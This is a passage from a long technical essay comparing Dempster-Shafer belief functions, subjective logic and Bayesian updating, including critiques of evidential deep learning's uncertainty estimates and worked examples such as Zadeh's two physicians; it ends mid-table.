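The Beta distribution gives some probability to values outside the interval from belief to plausibility, whereas Paaß's measurement model gave them none when the masses were exact. Here the belief is 0.6 and the plausibility 0.9, and more than a third of Beta(5, 1.67) lies outside that interval, split about evenly between the two sides. That is reasonable if the opinion rests on fewer than five cases, because a small sample never rules out a proportion completely.

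The 2 in these formulas is the conventional value of the prior weight, W. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) gives the general version for K outcomes. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes and has one parameter per outcome, α_k = W b_k/u + W a_k. The mean for outcome k is b_k + a_k u, so W affects the spread of the distribution but not its mean. The masses alone do not determine the number of cases observed, since b = 0.6 and u = 0.3 stand for four favourable cases if W = 2 and forty if W = 20.

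### Adding counts or applying Dempster's rule

Two people with separate experience can each hold the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Subjective logic combines them by adding their counts, which gives r = 8 and s = 1.33 and the opinion (0.706, 0.118, 0.176). Dempster's rule, with a conflict of 0.12, gives (0.818, 0.080, 0.102). The table adds the result for ten opinions of the same kind:

| Identical opinions | Adding counts (b, d, u) | Dempster's rule (b, d, u) |
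|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.100, 0.300 | 0.600, 0.100, 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.706, 0.118, 0.176 | 0.818, 0.080, 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.822, 0.137, 0.041 | 0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000 |

With more and more opinions, adding counts settles at a belief of 6/7, or 0.857, and Dempster's rule goes to 1.

Both answers can be right, but for different questions. Suppose the opinions come from customers of an online shop, and the proposition is that a parcel arrives on time. Each customer has seen a few parcels, six in seven of them on time. Ten customers together have seen ten times as many, in the same proportion, so the shop's on-time rate is probably close to 0.857, and it would be absurd to conclude that every parcel arrives on time.

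Now suppose the question is whether one particular parcel has arrived, and the ten opinions come from ten independent pieces of evidence about it. The parcel has either arrived or not, so there is no rate of 0.857 to estimate. Each piece of evidence favours arrival, so together they should leave little doubt.

Converting masses to counts causes problems when the evidence concerns a single case, as in Shafer's example of the witness Betty. Her testimony puts 0.9 on "a tree fell" and 0.1 on the whole frame, which translates into 18 observed falls and no non-falls, although she reported only one tree. If another independent witness of the same reliability agrees with her, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99 that the tree fell, because the testimony is uninformative only if both witnesses are unreliable. Adding the counts instead gives 36/38, or 0.947.

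The opposite mistake occurs with Fung and Chong's die, where the unknown is a set of frequencies. With infinitely many throws, no mass was left on the whole frame, but they also worked out the case of finitely many throws. Suppose each sensor watches 98 throws and sees its two outcomes equally often. By the formulas above, its masses are 0.49 on each outcome and 0.02 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives the number 2 a belief of 0.24 and a plausibility of 0.26. A fair die fits both records exactly, yet its probability of 1/6 for the number 2 is well below that interval.

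### Neural networks that output counts

The count reading found its largest use in machine learning. A standard image classifier ends with a step called softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. It does so even for an image unlike anything in the training data, and the top probability is often high. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced this step with one that keeps the outputs non-negative and treats them as counts e₁ to e_K, one for each class. With S equal to the sum of the counts plus K, the masses are

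b_k = e_k / S on each single class, and u = K / S on the whole frame.

The matching Dirichlet distribution has parameters e_k + 1, where e_k is the evidence count for class k. This is the mapping from subjective logic with uniform base rates and a prior weight of K, the number of classes, instead of 2. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* gives an example with ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one of them and an uncertainty of 0.2. The Dirichlet parameters then sum to S = 10/0.2 = 50, and the favoured class has 40 counts. With a prior weight of 2, the same masses would correspond to only eight counts. The mean probability of the favoured class is 0.82 under both prior weights, but its standard deviation is 0.054 with a prior weight of 10 and 0.116 with a prior weight of 2.

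Nobody supplies the counts. Each training image comes with one label, and the network has to learn how much evidence to output. The training loss has three parts for each image:

- the squared difference between the label and the mean of the Dirichlet distribution
- the variance of the Dirichlet distribution
- a penalty, with a weight λ, on evidence for the wrong classes, which measures how far the distribution is from a flat one

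Sensoy and colleagues tested both kinds of network on a handwritten 1 as they rotated it. The softmax network classified it, with high probability, as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also reported large gains over Bayesian neural networks in detecting images from outside the training distribution. The method became popular because it needs only one pass through a single network, whereas most rival methods need many passes or many networks. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, includes it and uses K/S as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

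Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains no matter how much we learn, as in the toss of a fair coin. If e_k behaved like a count, more training data would raise it, and K/S would fall toward zero. Several groups have tested whether this happens.

### Testing the learned counts

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived what an ideal network would learn from a large family of these losses. For the versions with a logarithmic error term, the best output for an image x is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k(x)/λ, where η_k(x) is the true probability of class k. These parameters do not depend on the number of training images. With ten classes, the uncertainty K/S is 10/20 = 0.5 when λ = 0.1 and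 10/110 ≈ 0.09 when λ = 0.01. The best output for the squared-error loss does not depend on the number of images either, although it has no simple formula.

This happens because every image adds one error term and one penalty to the loss, so doubling the data doubles both and leaves the best compromise between them unchanged. In Bayesian updating, the prior enters only once, and the data eventually outweigh it. The 2018 penalty, which Shen and colleagues simplified, exempts evidence for the correct class but is also added once per image.

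They confirmed the prediction on real images. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty on held-out images stayed almost constant. They also varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested how well the networks picked out images from four other sources. Smaller values of λ always did better. This makes sense because a detector benefits from a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, but it has nothing to do with how much evidence there is.

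Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the learned distribution with a target they could compute. Their problem had one input x between 0 and 0.5 and a yes-or-no label, with the probability of "yes" equal to 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). To measure the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, they drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the predictions varied. They then trained evidential networks of the same size on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

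Without a penalty, one type of loss produced distributions concentrated almost at a single point, which made them far too confident. With the penalty, the distributions were wider but still differed substantially from the target, especially where there were no data. This pattern changed little across six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. Another test trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting points. Under the first loss, again without the penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Under a loss that depends only on the mean prediction, the parameters varied widely between runs, because many Beta distributions have the same mean.

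Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total that the network distributes over the training examples. The resulting values can still rank images, with a higher value suggesting a stranger image, but a value of 0.3 has no meaning on its own. The method works well at detecting unfamiliar images because that task needs only a ranking. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the 2018 method had an average area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.90 across the four outside sources. A network trained to imitate many networks, each fitted to a different subset of the data, reached about 0.92, and its epistemic uncertainty did fall with more data, but it takes much more computation to train.

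Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, identify the statistical model that the training implicitly fits. In that model, every training image has its own vector of class probabilities, and its label is a single observation of that vector with weight 1/λ. Ten thousand similar pictures of cats therefore give ten thousand separate counts of 1/λ, which are not added together because the model does not assume that similar images share class probabilities.

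Their remedy restores the pooling by multiplying the predicted class probabilities by the size of the training set and the estimated density of training images around x, so that the evidence is roughly the number of similar examples. They prove that the distribution then concentrates around the true class probabilities as data grow, provided that the estimates of the density and the class probabilities also converge. But density is hard to estimate for images, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based methods could perform poorly even in moderate dimensions. The estimated density also depends on the units of the inputs, so rescaling them changes the evidence.

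### The defenders' replies

Proponents have mostly changed the method or its interpretation instead of disputing these results. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the network's outputs as pseudo-counts in a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which a weight controls how much each observation counts. They accept that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They interpret it as "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities for one input under a fixed network, and say that uncertainty about the network itself is absent because training keeps only one network. This interpretation is consistent, but it gives up the claim that made K/S attractive, which was that K/S measures how much the data leave unknown.

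*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty far from the training data as an intended effect of the prior and the penalty. This addresses a complaint about unfamiliar images, but not Shen and colleagues' result, which concerns familiar ones.

Chen and colleagues instead drop both the variance term and the penalty and fit only the mean of the Dirichlet distribution to the labels. They also let the user tune the prior weight, and report better performance across several benchmarks. But Jürgens and colleagues had already shown that a loss of this kind leaves the total count undetermined, so a good ranking would have to come from how the network happens to generalise. Tang (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, defends the choice of e_k + 1. He agrees that it had lacked a theoretical guarantee, and proves that it minimises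 an upper bound on the error on new data. Minimising a bound does not guarantee the lowest error, so both findings can hold.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on how people click on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism but uses the method as a heuristic proxy for uncertainty.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that if second-order predictions are calibrated, their spread carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean. Predictions are calibrated in this sense if, among all cases that receive the same distribution, the outcome's frequency equals the mean of that distribution. Beta(5, 1.67) and Beta(500, 167) both have a mean of 0.75, so in a calibrated system both groups of cases turn out positive 75 per cent of the time. The size of the counts is therefore irrelevant to a bet on a single case, but it matters for deciding whether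 to collect more data, or how far to move the estimate when more arrive. Hoarau's experiments covered Bayesian networks and ensembles, not evidential models.

### Masses on larger sets

All these constructions put mass only on single worlds and on the whole frame. The running example also has 0.4 on {W2, W3}, and no Dirichlet distribution has a parameter for that. An analyst who wants one must move the 0.4 elsewhere. With a prior weight of 3 and uniform base rates, the results are:

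| Treatment of the 0.4 | Second-order distribution | Mean for W1, W2, W3 |
|---|---|---|
| Move it to the whole frame | Dirichlet(2.5, 1, 1.5) | 0.500, 0.200, 0.300 |
| Split it equally | Dirichlet(5.5, 4, 5.5) | 0.367, 0.267, 0.367 |
| Keep it as a count for the pair | not a Dirichlet | 0.367, 0.181, 0.452 |

Moving the mass to the whole frame discards the evidence against W1. Splitting it equally adds three observations of W2, although the source never reported W2 by itself.

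The last row extends the model. The masses 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 become 4.5 reports of W1, 1.5 of W3 and 6 of "W2 or W3", and the density is proportional to p₁^4.5 × p₃^1.5 × (p₂ + p₃)^6. Chen and colleagues mention a version of evidential deep learning, which they call hypernomial, that similarly extends opinions to larger sets. The extended distribution no longer treats W2 and W3 alike, and gives W3 the larger share because the source sometimes names W3 alone but never W2 alone.

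The factor (p₂ + p₃) is Fung and Chong's likelihood for a report such as "odd", and it assumes coarsening at random. If the counts grow in the same proportions, the distribution converges to (0.375, 0, 0.625), the frequencies that coarsening at random required earlier in the running example.

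## A mass function as a likelihood

When the only unknown is which world is true and the analyst already has a probability for each world, Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem give the same answer for any mass function. Counts and second-order distributions are then unnecessary.

To see why, treat the prior π as a mass function whose focal sets are all single worlds, and combine it with m. Pairing {w} with a focal set A gives {w} if A contains w and the empty set if it does not. Only single worlds can therefore receive mass, and w collects the product π(w) m(A) from every A that contains it. The sum of m(A) over those sets is the plausibility of w, so after rescaling

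(π ⊕ m)(w) = π(w) Pl({w}) / Σ π(w′) Pl({w′}), over all worlds w′.

This is Bayes' theorem with the likelihood λ(w) = Pl({w}), and the update uses nothing about m except its contour function.

Suppose the three diseases of the running example have prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying by the contour (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.21, which sum to 0.61, so the posterior is about 0.164, 0.492 and 0.344. *Evidential-EM Algorithm Applied to Progressively Censored Observations* (2015) points out that the conflict κ is 1 minus the average plausibility under the prior, so here κ is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

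Pearl stated the equivalence in 1990 as a reason to prefer likelihoods, which are easier to handle. *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) traces the idea back to Dempster, who wrote in 1968 that the upper probability is the appropriate likelihood and contains all the information in the sample.

A Bayesian network assigns a probability to every combination of its nodes' states, so the theorem covers it too. In the gallstone network, suppose a nurse's half-heard answer supports "pain" to degree 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The contour is 1 for pain and 0.4 for no pain, and the analyst enters these values at the pain node as virtual evidence. The probability of pain rises from 0.4 to 0.625, that of a gallstone from 0.2 to 0.275, and that of a positive scan from 0.26 to 0.32. Applying Dempster's rule to all eight combinations of states gives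 the same three probabilities.

A mass function can also concern two nodes at once, and then the analyst needs the plausibility of each pair of states. Cobb and Shenoy give an air defence example with three levels of visibility, v1 to v3, and two kinds of missile guidance, g1 and g2. The masses are 0.6 on "v1", 0.3 on "g1, with visibility v1 or v2" and 0.1 on the whole frame. If the analyst drops visibility from the mass function first, g1 has plausibility 1 and g2 has 0.7, which rescale to 0.588 and 0.412. If the analyst instead sums the six joint plausibilities over visibility and rescales, the result is 0.625 and 0.375. Summing treats the three levels of visibility as equally probable, which the analyst never assumed. The problem does not arise in a complete network, because the analyst enters all six plausibilities and the network weights them by its own probabilities.

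### The partly reliable witness

The simplest kind of evidence assigns mass p, its support for B, to a set B and the remaining 1 − p to the whole frame. Worlds inside B then have plausibility 1 and worlds outside it have 1 − p, so the likelihood ratio in favour of B is 1/(1 − p). Support of 0.5 doubles the odds on B, 0.9 multiplies them by 10, and 0.99 by 100.

Pearl thought this translation matched how people talk. Someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to believe B more than before, even if the listener already gave B a probability above 20%. The formula turns the remark into a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which always raises the probability. Pearl concluded that people state absolute probabilities to tell others how to update, and that belief functions might be best used as an interface between a human assessor and a program that works with likelihoods.

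The ratio has a hidden premise, which Shafer's witness Betty makes visible. She is reliable with probability 0.9, and she says that a tree has fallen on the car. A Bayesian needs two more numbers:

- s is the chance that a reliable Betty would say this if a tree had fallen.
- r is the chance that an unreliable Betty would say it, whatever had happened.

The likelihood ratio is (0.9s + 0.1r) / 0.1r, or 1 + 9s/r. It equals 10, the value from the formula, only when s = r. If a reliable Betty would certainly mention a fallen tree (s = 1) and an unreliable one would invent such a story one time in a hundred (r = 0.01), the ratio is 901. With a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that a tree fell on the car, a ratio of 10 gives a posterior of 1 per cent, and a ratio of 901 gives 47 per cent.

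The same holds for Shafer's coded messages. The probability of receiving the message in world w is Σ m(A) α(A | w), where α(A | w) is the chance that the sender chooses the set A when w is true. This is proportional to the plausibility of w if α has the same value for every focal set and every world in it. That condition is stricter than coarsening at random, which lets the value differ between sets. The Betty example satisfies coarsening at random for any s and r. The theorem therefore guarantees that Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem agree when the contour is used as the likelihood, but whether the contour is the probability of the evidence depends on the source.

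Engineers who combine data from several sensors have used the same formula. Ronald Mahler, a specialist in tracking, represents an ambiguous reading as a random set. He defines its "generalized likelihood" in world w as the probability that the set contains the reading w would produce. For a mass function on the worlds, this is the plausibility of w. Unlike the probabilities in a measurement distribution, generalized likelihoods do not sum to 1 over the possible readings. For example, with three worlds, four sets contain W1, and a definite report of any of them has a likelihood of 1 under W1. Updating on a reading already received depends only on the ratios of the likelihoods between worlds, so the method can work, but it assumes the condition on α without argument.

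### Combining several items

Contour functions multiply under Dempster's rule, up to a constant factor, because the intersection of B and C contains w exactly when both B and C do. Before normalization, the combined mass on sets containing w is therefore Pl₁({w}) × Pl₂({w}). Dempster's rule then divides this product by 1 − κ, which is the same for every world. Combining two mass functions and then taking the contour therefore gives the same ratios between worlds as multiplying their two contours.

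Dividing a contour function by its sum gives a probability distribution, an operation called the plausibility transform. According to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), Frans Voorbraak introduced it as an approximation to reduce the computation that belief functions require, and proved that the resulting distribution can replace the mass function without changing the result when the mass function is combined with a probability distribution. Cobb and Shenoy go further and regard the transformed distribution as an equivalent encoding of the evidence.

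They compare it with the pignistic transform on a problem with 30 sensors that classify an aircraft as friend or foe. Ten sensors support "friend" to degree 0.99 and one supports "foe" to the same degree. The other 19 give support to degree 0.9, one for "friend" and 18 for "foe". By the witness formula, the strong sensors favour "friend" by a net factor of 100⁹ and the weak ones favour "foe" by 10¹⁷, so "friend" is ahead by 10 to 1. Dempster's rule gives "friend" a belief of 0.909. Converting each report by the pignistic transform and multiplying the results gives "foe" a probability of 0.918.

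The pignistic transform splits the uncommitted mass evenly, so a mass of 0.9 becomes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 19 instead of the formula's 10. For the strong sensors the ratio is 199 instead of 100. Both ratios are nearly double the formula's, but there are 17 surplus weak sensors and only 9 surplus strong ones, so the doubling favours "foe". A ratio of 19 is correct if an unreliable sensor guesses by a fair coin toss, and 10 is correct if it would have given the same report anyway. The 30 masses are not enough to tell which kind of sensor the air force bought.

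The same gap appears in robot mapping, where a robot stores the probability that each grid cell is occupied. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) translates each sensor reading into a mass function whose pignistic probability matches the Bayesian one. Bayesian updating and Dempster's rule then agree exactly on one observation but diverge on repeated ones. The paper attributes the divergence to the cap that robot maps place on the Bayesian value and to the rescaling in Dempster's rule, which it says has no Bayesian counterpart.

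Translating a reading into a mass can create a gap between Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem, even without a cap or any conflict. A reading that makes occupation 70 per cent probable becomes a mass of 0.4 on "occupied" and 0.6 on the frame. Combining two such readings by Dempster's rule gives a pignistic probability of 0.82, while Bayes' theorem gives 0.845. If the mass on "occupied" is 4/7 instead, the contour has the right ratio of 7 to 3, and the plausibility transform agrees with Bayes' theorem after any number of readings. Rescaling preserves this agreement because it divides both plausibilities by the same number.

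The plausibility transform fails in a different way when it is used to describe what someone believes. In an example that Cobb and Shenoy take from Smets and Robert Kennes, a mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin. Heads means Mary, and tails means Peter or Paul, but nobody knows how he picks between the two men. The masses are 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}, so each suspect has plausibility 0.5, and the transform gives Mary a probability of 1/3 although her chance is known to be 1/2. If tails could mean any of four men, the transform would give her 1/5.

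The plausibility transform in effect adds a uniform prior over the suspects, but here the masses are already the prior. *Plato's Cave in the Dempster-Shafer land* accordingly applies the plausibility transform to updates to belief and the pignistic transform to absolute belief.

### The same report twice

Suppose a second, independent source reports the same masses as in the running example. Half of each report's mass excludes W1 (0.1 on {W3} and 0.4 on {W2, W3}), but only 0.3 excludes W3, so repetition favours W3. The table shows the effect on W1 and on the normalised contour, which is also the posterior from a uniform prior.

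| Reports | W1, frequencies that fit every report | W1, belief to plausibility by Dempster's rule | Normalised contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.300–0.500 | 0.278, 0.333, 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.300–0.357 | 0.227, 0.327, 0.445 |
| 10 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.033–0.033 | 0.028, 0.171, 0.801 |

On the compatible-distributions reading, the second report sets the same limits as the first, so the set of distributions doesn't change. Ten reports that W1 accounts for between 30 and 50 per cent of cases are no reason to think it accounts for 3 per cent. On the evidence reading, ten independent tests have all leaned slightly towards W3 for one patient, so 80 per cent for W3 is reasonable. Cobb and Shenoy prove that, in general, if one world is more plausible than every other, repeating the report drives its plausibility to 1 and the others' to 0.

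Eastwood and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Information Fusion on Belief Networks*, read belief and plausibility as bounds on probability but still want to accumulate evidence. They give each source its own copy of the unknown variable, with its own distribution, and then condition on all the copies being equal. For exact probabilities, this amounts to multiplying the distributions and rescaling the result. For sets of distributions, they require a "containment property": the fused set must include every result of picking one distribution from each source and fusing them.

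Dempster's rule violates this property. Fusing (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives W1 a probability of 0.833, and fusing (0.3, 0, 0.7) with itself gives 0.155. Both are far outside the interval from 0.300 to 0.357. To satisfy the containment property for two copies of the running example, the interval must cover at least 0.155 to 0.833, so a second report that agrees with the first makes W1 more uncertain.

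An older model makes the narrow interval easier to understand. Hummel and Landy (1986), in *Evidence as Opinions of Experts*, interpret a mass function as the statistics of a panel of experts, each of whom lists the worlds they consider possible. In a panel of ten for the running example, three experts list only W1, one lists only W3, four list W2 and W3, and two list every world. The plausibility of a world is the share of experts who list it.

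Combining two panels means forming every committee with one member from each, 100 in all. Each committee keeps the worlds on both members' lists. Thirty committees have no world in common and drop out. Of the other 70, 21 keep only W1, 13 keep only W3, 32 keep W2 and W3, and 4 keep all the worlds. W1 has belief 21/70 and plausibility 25/70, the same values Dempster's rule gives.

Hummel and Landy show that each committee behaves like a Bayesian. If every expert has a full probability distribution, a committee multiplies its members' probabilities for each world, divides by the prior and rescales. Dempster's rule results from recording only which worlds have nonzero probability for each committee, then counting the committees for each set of worlds. The formula looks non-Bayesian because it describes the statistics of many pairs of updaters rather than the opinion of any one pair.

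In this model, the masses also omit the strength of the experts' opinions, so an expert who gives W1 a probability of 0.99 counts the same as one who gives it 0.001. Hummel and Landy suggested keeping this information by assuming that the logarithms of the experts' updating factors follow a normal distribution. We can then combine two panels by adding their means and covariances. For 20 worlds, this representation needs 230 numbers, while a general mass function needs more than a million. Hummel and Landy also thought it might be more reasonable for one set of experts to revise their opinions as news arrives than for all possible pairs to confer.

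### Independence and shared information

Multiplying likelihoods is correct if the items of evidence are independent given the true world, so that P(e₁ and e₂ | w) = P(e₁ | w) P(e₂ | w) for every w. Two witnesses with reliability 0.9 and unrelated failures give a likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 = 100, which matches the belief of 0.99 that Dempster's rule gave for Betty and a second witness. If, half of the time, the second witness repeats what the first one said, the chance that both are unreliable rises from 0.01 to 0.055, and the ratio falls to about 18. If the second always repeats the first, the ratio is 10.

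It is often hard to tell whether sources are independent. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* describes a physician who takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. The two X-rays count as one piece of information, whereas an X-ray and a laboratory test can count as two. Identical sensors that measure one property of a product are easier to mistake for independent sources. No sensor influences another, so the measurements are independent in the ordinary sense, but they repeat the same argument without adding to it.

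Sources that yield identical numbers are not necessarily dependent, either. Daniel's example is the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. The forecast from the day before was for sun, a postcard sent that day mentions boats in the sunshine, and a newspaper photograph shows a clear sky. All three might yield the same mass function and still be separate evidence. Daniel once received an anonymous review that rejected an analysis on the grounds that two belief functions with equal values must be "the same information".

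In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo generalises Dempster's rule to sources whose independence is doubtful. The generalised rule selects, from a range of possible combinations, the least specific of those with the smallest conflict. A Bayesian would have to model the dependence, for example by estimating how often the second witness repeats the first. Cattaneo's rule doesn't need this estimate, but it cannot recover the ratio of 18 without it.

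Sources can also share a prior. Eastwood and Yanushkevich describe a machine whose three sensors each report a probability that it is working: 0.45, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying these and rescaling gives 0.12. In a companion example, the same machine has a 0.9 prior probability of working. If each sensor's report already included that prior, the product would count it three times. Hummel and Landy's formula corrects for this by dividing by the prior once for each source after the first, which lowers the probability to about 0.0017.

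Jean Dezert and colleagues, who developed a rival theory for combining conflicting evidence, deny that Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' theorem. They point out that, given two posterior probability distributions from different sources, the rule multiplies them without dividing by the prior, so it matches the Bayesian answer only if the prior is uniform. They are right about posteriors, but the equivalence theorem concerns one prior and any number of likelihoods, so the objection does not apply to it. The error they describe is still easy to make, because a report such as "0.6 that the machine is working" could be either a posterior or a likelihood.

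### Zadeh's two physicians

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, two physicians examine a patient who has meningitis, a contusion or a brain tumour. One gives 0.99 to contusion and 0.01 to tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the physicians' masses and discards the products of contradictory diagnoses, a conflict of 0.9999. This leaves only 0.0001 on tumour, which is rescaled to 1. The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although both physicians thought it very unlikely.

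Multiplying likelihoods gives the same result. The contours over contusion, meningitis and tumour are (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.99, 0.01), and their product is zero except for tumour. Any Bayesian with a positive prior for tumour becomes certain of it. Hummel and Landy's panels illustrate why. Two panels of 100 experts form 10,000 two-person committees, and the members of only one committee agree on a diagnosis. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer Bayes' theorem to Dempster's rule.

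The zeros in the contours make tumour certain. According to the first physician's report, the evidence would be impossible if the patient had meningitis. If each physician moves one percentage point of mass from the favourite diagnosis to the whole frame, the contours become (0.99, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.99, 0.02). The products are 0.0099, 0.0099 and 0.0004, and with a uniform prior the probability of tumour falls from 100 to 2 per cent.

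Daniel defends the original answer if both physicians are fully reliable, because each has then excluded one diagnosis and only the tumour remains. In practice, the numbers may not reflect what the physicians meant. He suggests that the first might have intended 0.89 on contusion, 0.01 on tumour and 0.10 on the whole frame, and the second 0.80 on meningitis, 0.01 on tumour, 0.05 on {meningitis, tumour} and 0.14 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives 0.550 to contusion, 0.353 to meningitis and 0.013 to tumour, an unsurprising result.

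Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager's version transfers the conflicting mass to the whole frame, which leaves 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 uncommitted. Read as a likelihood, this is almost flat, so a Bayesian who used it would barely change the prior. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule puts 0.9801 on {contusion, meningitis}, which is close to what most people expect. Koichi Yamada's compromise gives contusion and meningitis nearly half each and tumour 0.0003. Daniel finds that odd too, because both physicians put 0.01 on the tumour and it is the only diagnosis they agree is possible. These rules do not multiply contours, so a Bayesian who applies them to reports from independent sources will not get the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives.

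If the physicians' figures in Zadeh's example describe frequencies among similar patients, each mass function is an exact distribution. In one, 99 per cent of such patients have a contusion, and in the other none do. No distribution satisfies both, so the sensible conclusion is that at least one physician has the frequencies wrong.

### Different mass functions, one likelihood

Every mass function determines a likelihood, but different mass functions can determine the same one. The running example has the same contour as a mass function that gives W1 zero belief. Mass functions with proportional contours also give the same update, since only ratios matter. Cobb and Shenoy compare a vacuous mass function on three worlds, one with mass 1/3 on each world, and one halfway between them. All three leave every prior unchanged.

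Going from a likelihood to a mass function therefore requires an extra principle. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) lists three requirements from a 2014 article by Denœux. The belief function must depend only on the likelihood, it must give the Bayesian posterior when combined with a prior, and it must commit the user to as little as possible. Only one belief function meets all three. Its focal sets are nested, and its contour is the likelihood divided by its maximum. For the ratios 5 : 6 : 7 in the running example, it assigns masses of 1/7 to {W3}, 1/7 to {W2, W3} and 5/7 to the whole frame. For the nurse's earlier likelihood vector of (3, 1), it assigns 2/3 to "pain" and leaves 1/3 uncommitted.

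*Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) points out that this least commitment principle requires ordering belief functions by how informative they are, and that there is more than one way to do so. The nested solution can also depend on whether the data are processed together or in parts. Suppose a coin is either type A, which lands heads two times in three, or type B, which lands heads one time in three. A single head is twice as probable under A, so its nested mass function has 0.5 on {A} and 0.5 on the frame. A single tail has 0.5 on {B} and 0.5 on the frame. Dempster's rule combines them into 1/3 on {A}, 1/3 on {B} and 1/3 on the frame. But a head followed by a tail has probability 2/9 under both types, so processing the two tosses together gives the vacuous mass function, with no belief in either type.

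One solution is to multiply the contours, divide the product by its largest value and rebuild the nested masses. *Deriving And Combining Continuous Possibility Functions in the Framework of Evidential Reasoning* (2013) shows that this method never gives a single world a lower plausibility than Dempster's rule does. For the coin, each type has plausibility 1 under this method and 2/3 under Dempster's rule.

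*Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (Walley, 1987) works out, for a finite set of hypotheses, which representations of data allow Dempster's rule to combine independent observations, and which make it consistent with Bayes' rule. These requirements determine the representation except for an arbitrary partition of the hypotheses and an arbitrary scale. Walley concluded that Dempster's rule is not generally suitable for combining independent observations with each other or with prior beliefs.

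The theorem at the start of this section still holds, because it assumes a complete prior and depends only on the contour. In the coin example, (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 1) have the same ratio. Walley proposed a different rule for independent statistical evidence. Cinicioglu and Shenoy (2006) show in *On Walley's Combination Rule for Statistical Evidence* that his rule and Dempster's rule give the same probabilities after the plausibility transform.

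Pearl wrote sceptically that belief functions carry more information than likelihoods, "but where is this structural information ever used?" Adding a complete prior destroys this information, so it could only be useful earlier, while someone is still collecting and pooling evidence. An expert might be more comfortable assigning weight to classes than to individual worlds. The structure might also help to trace the sources of a contradiction or show where the evidence is thin, though Pearl did not think the gap between belief and plausibility measured either conflict or ignorance.

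The 1992 discussion of his article did not settle the matter. In his rejoinder, Pearl complained that Dubois and Prade had focused on the formula's history and its resemblance to possibility theory, a related calculus. He also complained that Smets had called the proposal "not so enlightening" without explaining why it would not work. Greg Provan had accused Pearl of opposing all methods but one, and Pearl replied that Provan had overlooked a proposal that gave belief functions a role. Pearl asked for a convincing demonstration that the details matter and that likelihoods cannot replace them.

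In their reply a decade later, Cobb and Shenoy concede much of this. They value belief functions for building a model from distinct items of evidence, which discourages double counting, and then convert the model to probabilities to compute and decide. They note that no general decision theory exploits the difference between ignorance and equal chances. They cite a theory by Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy that does, but it covers only a special class of belief functions that arise from statistical evidence. It can account for Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, a preference that a single probability distribution cannot represent. This explanation depends on leaving some worlds without a prior probability.

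## Updating when the prior is incomplete

Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem agree exactly only if each individual world has a prior probability, and often nobody can supply all of these. Suppose the running example describes a population of patients: 30 per cent have W1, 10 per cent have W3, 40 per cent have W2 or W3 in unknown shares, and 20 per cent could have any of the three. An error-free test then rules out W3 for a patient picked at random. The starting state is now a mass function, and two common rules for updating it give different answers.

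One way to update is Dempster conditioning, whose result for "not W3" appeared earlier. The other is to condition every compatible distribution on "not W3" by Bayes' theorem and report the lowest and highest results. For W1, the lowest is 0.3/0.9 = 0.333, from the distribution (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the highest is 0.5/0.5 = 1, from (0.5, 0, 0.5).

| | Before the test | Dempster conditioning | Conditioning every distribution |
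|---|---|---|---|
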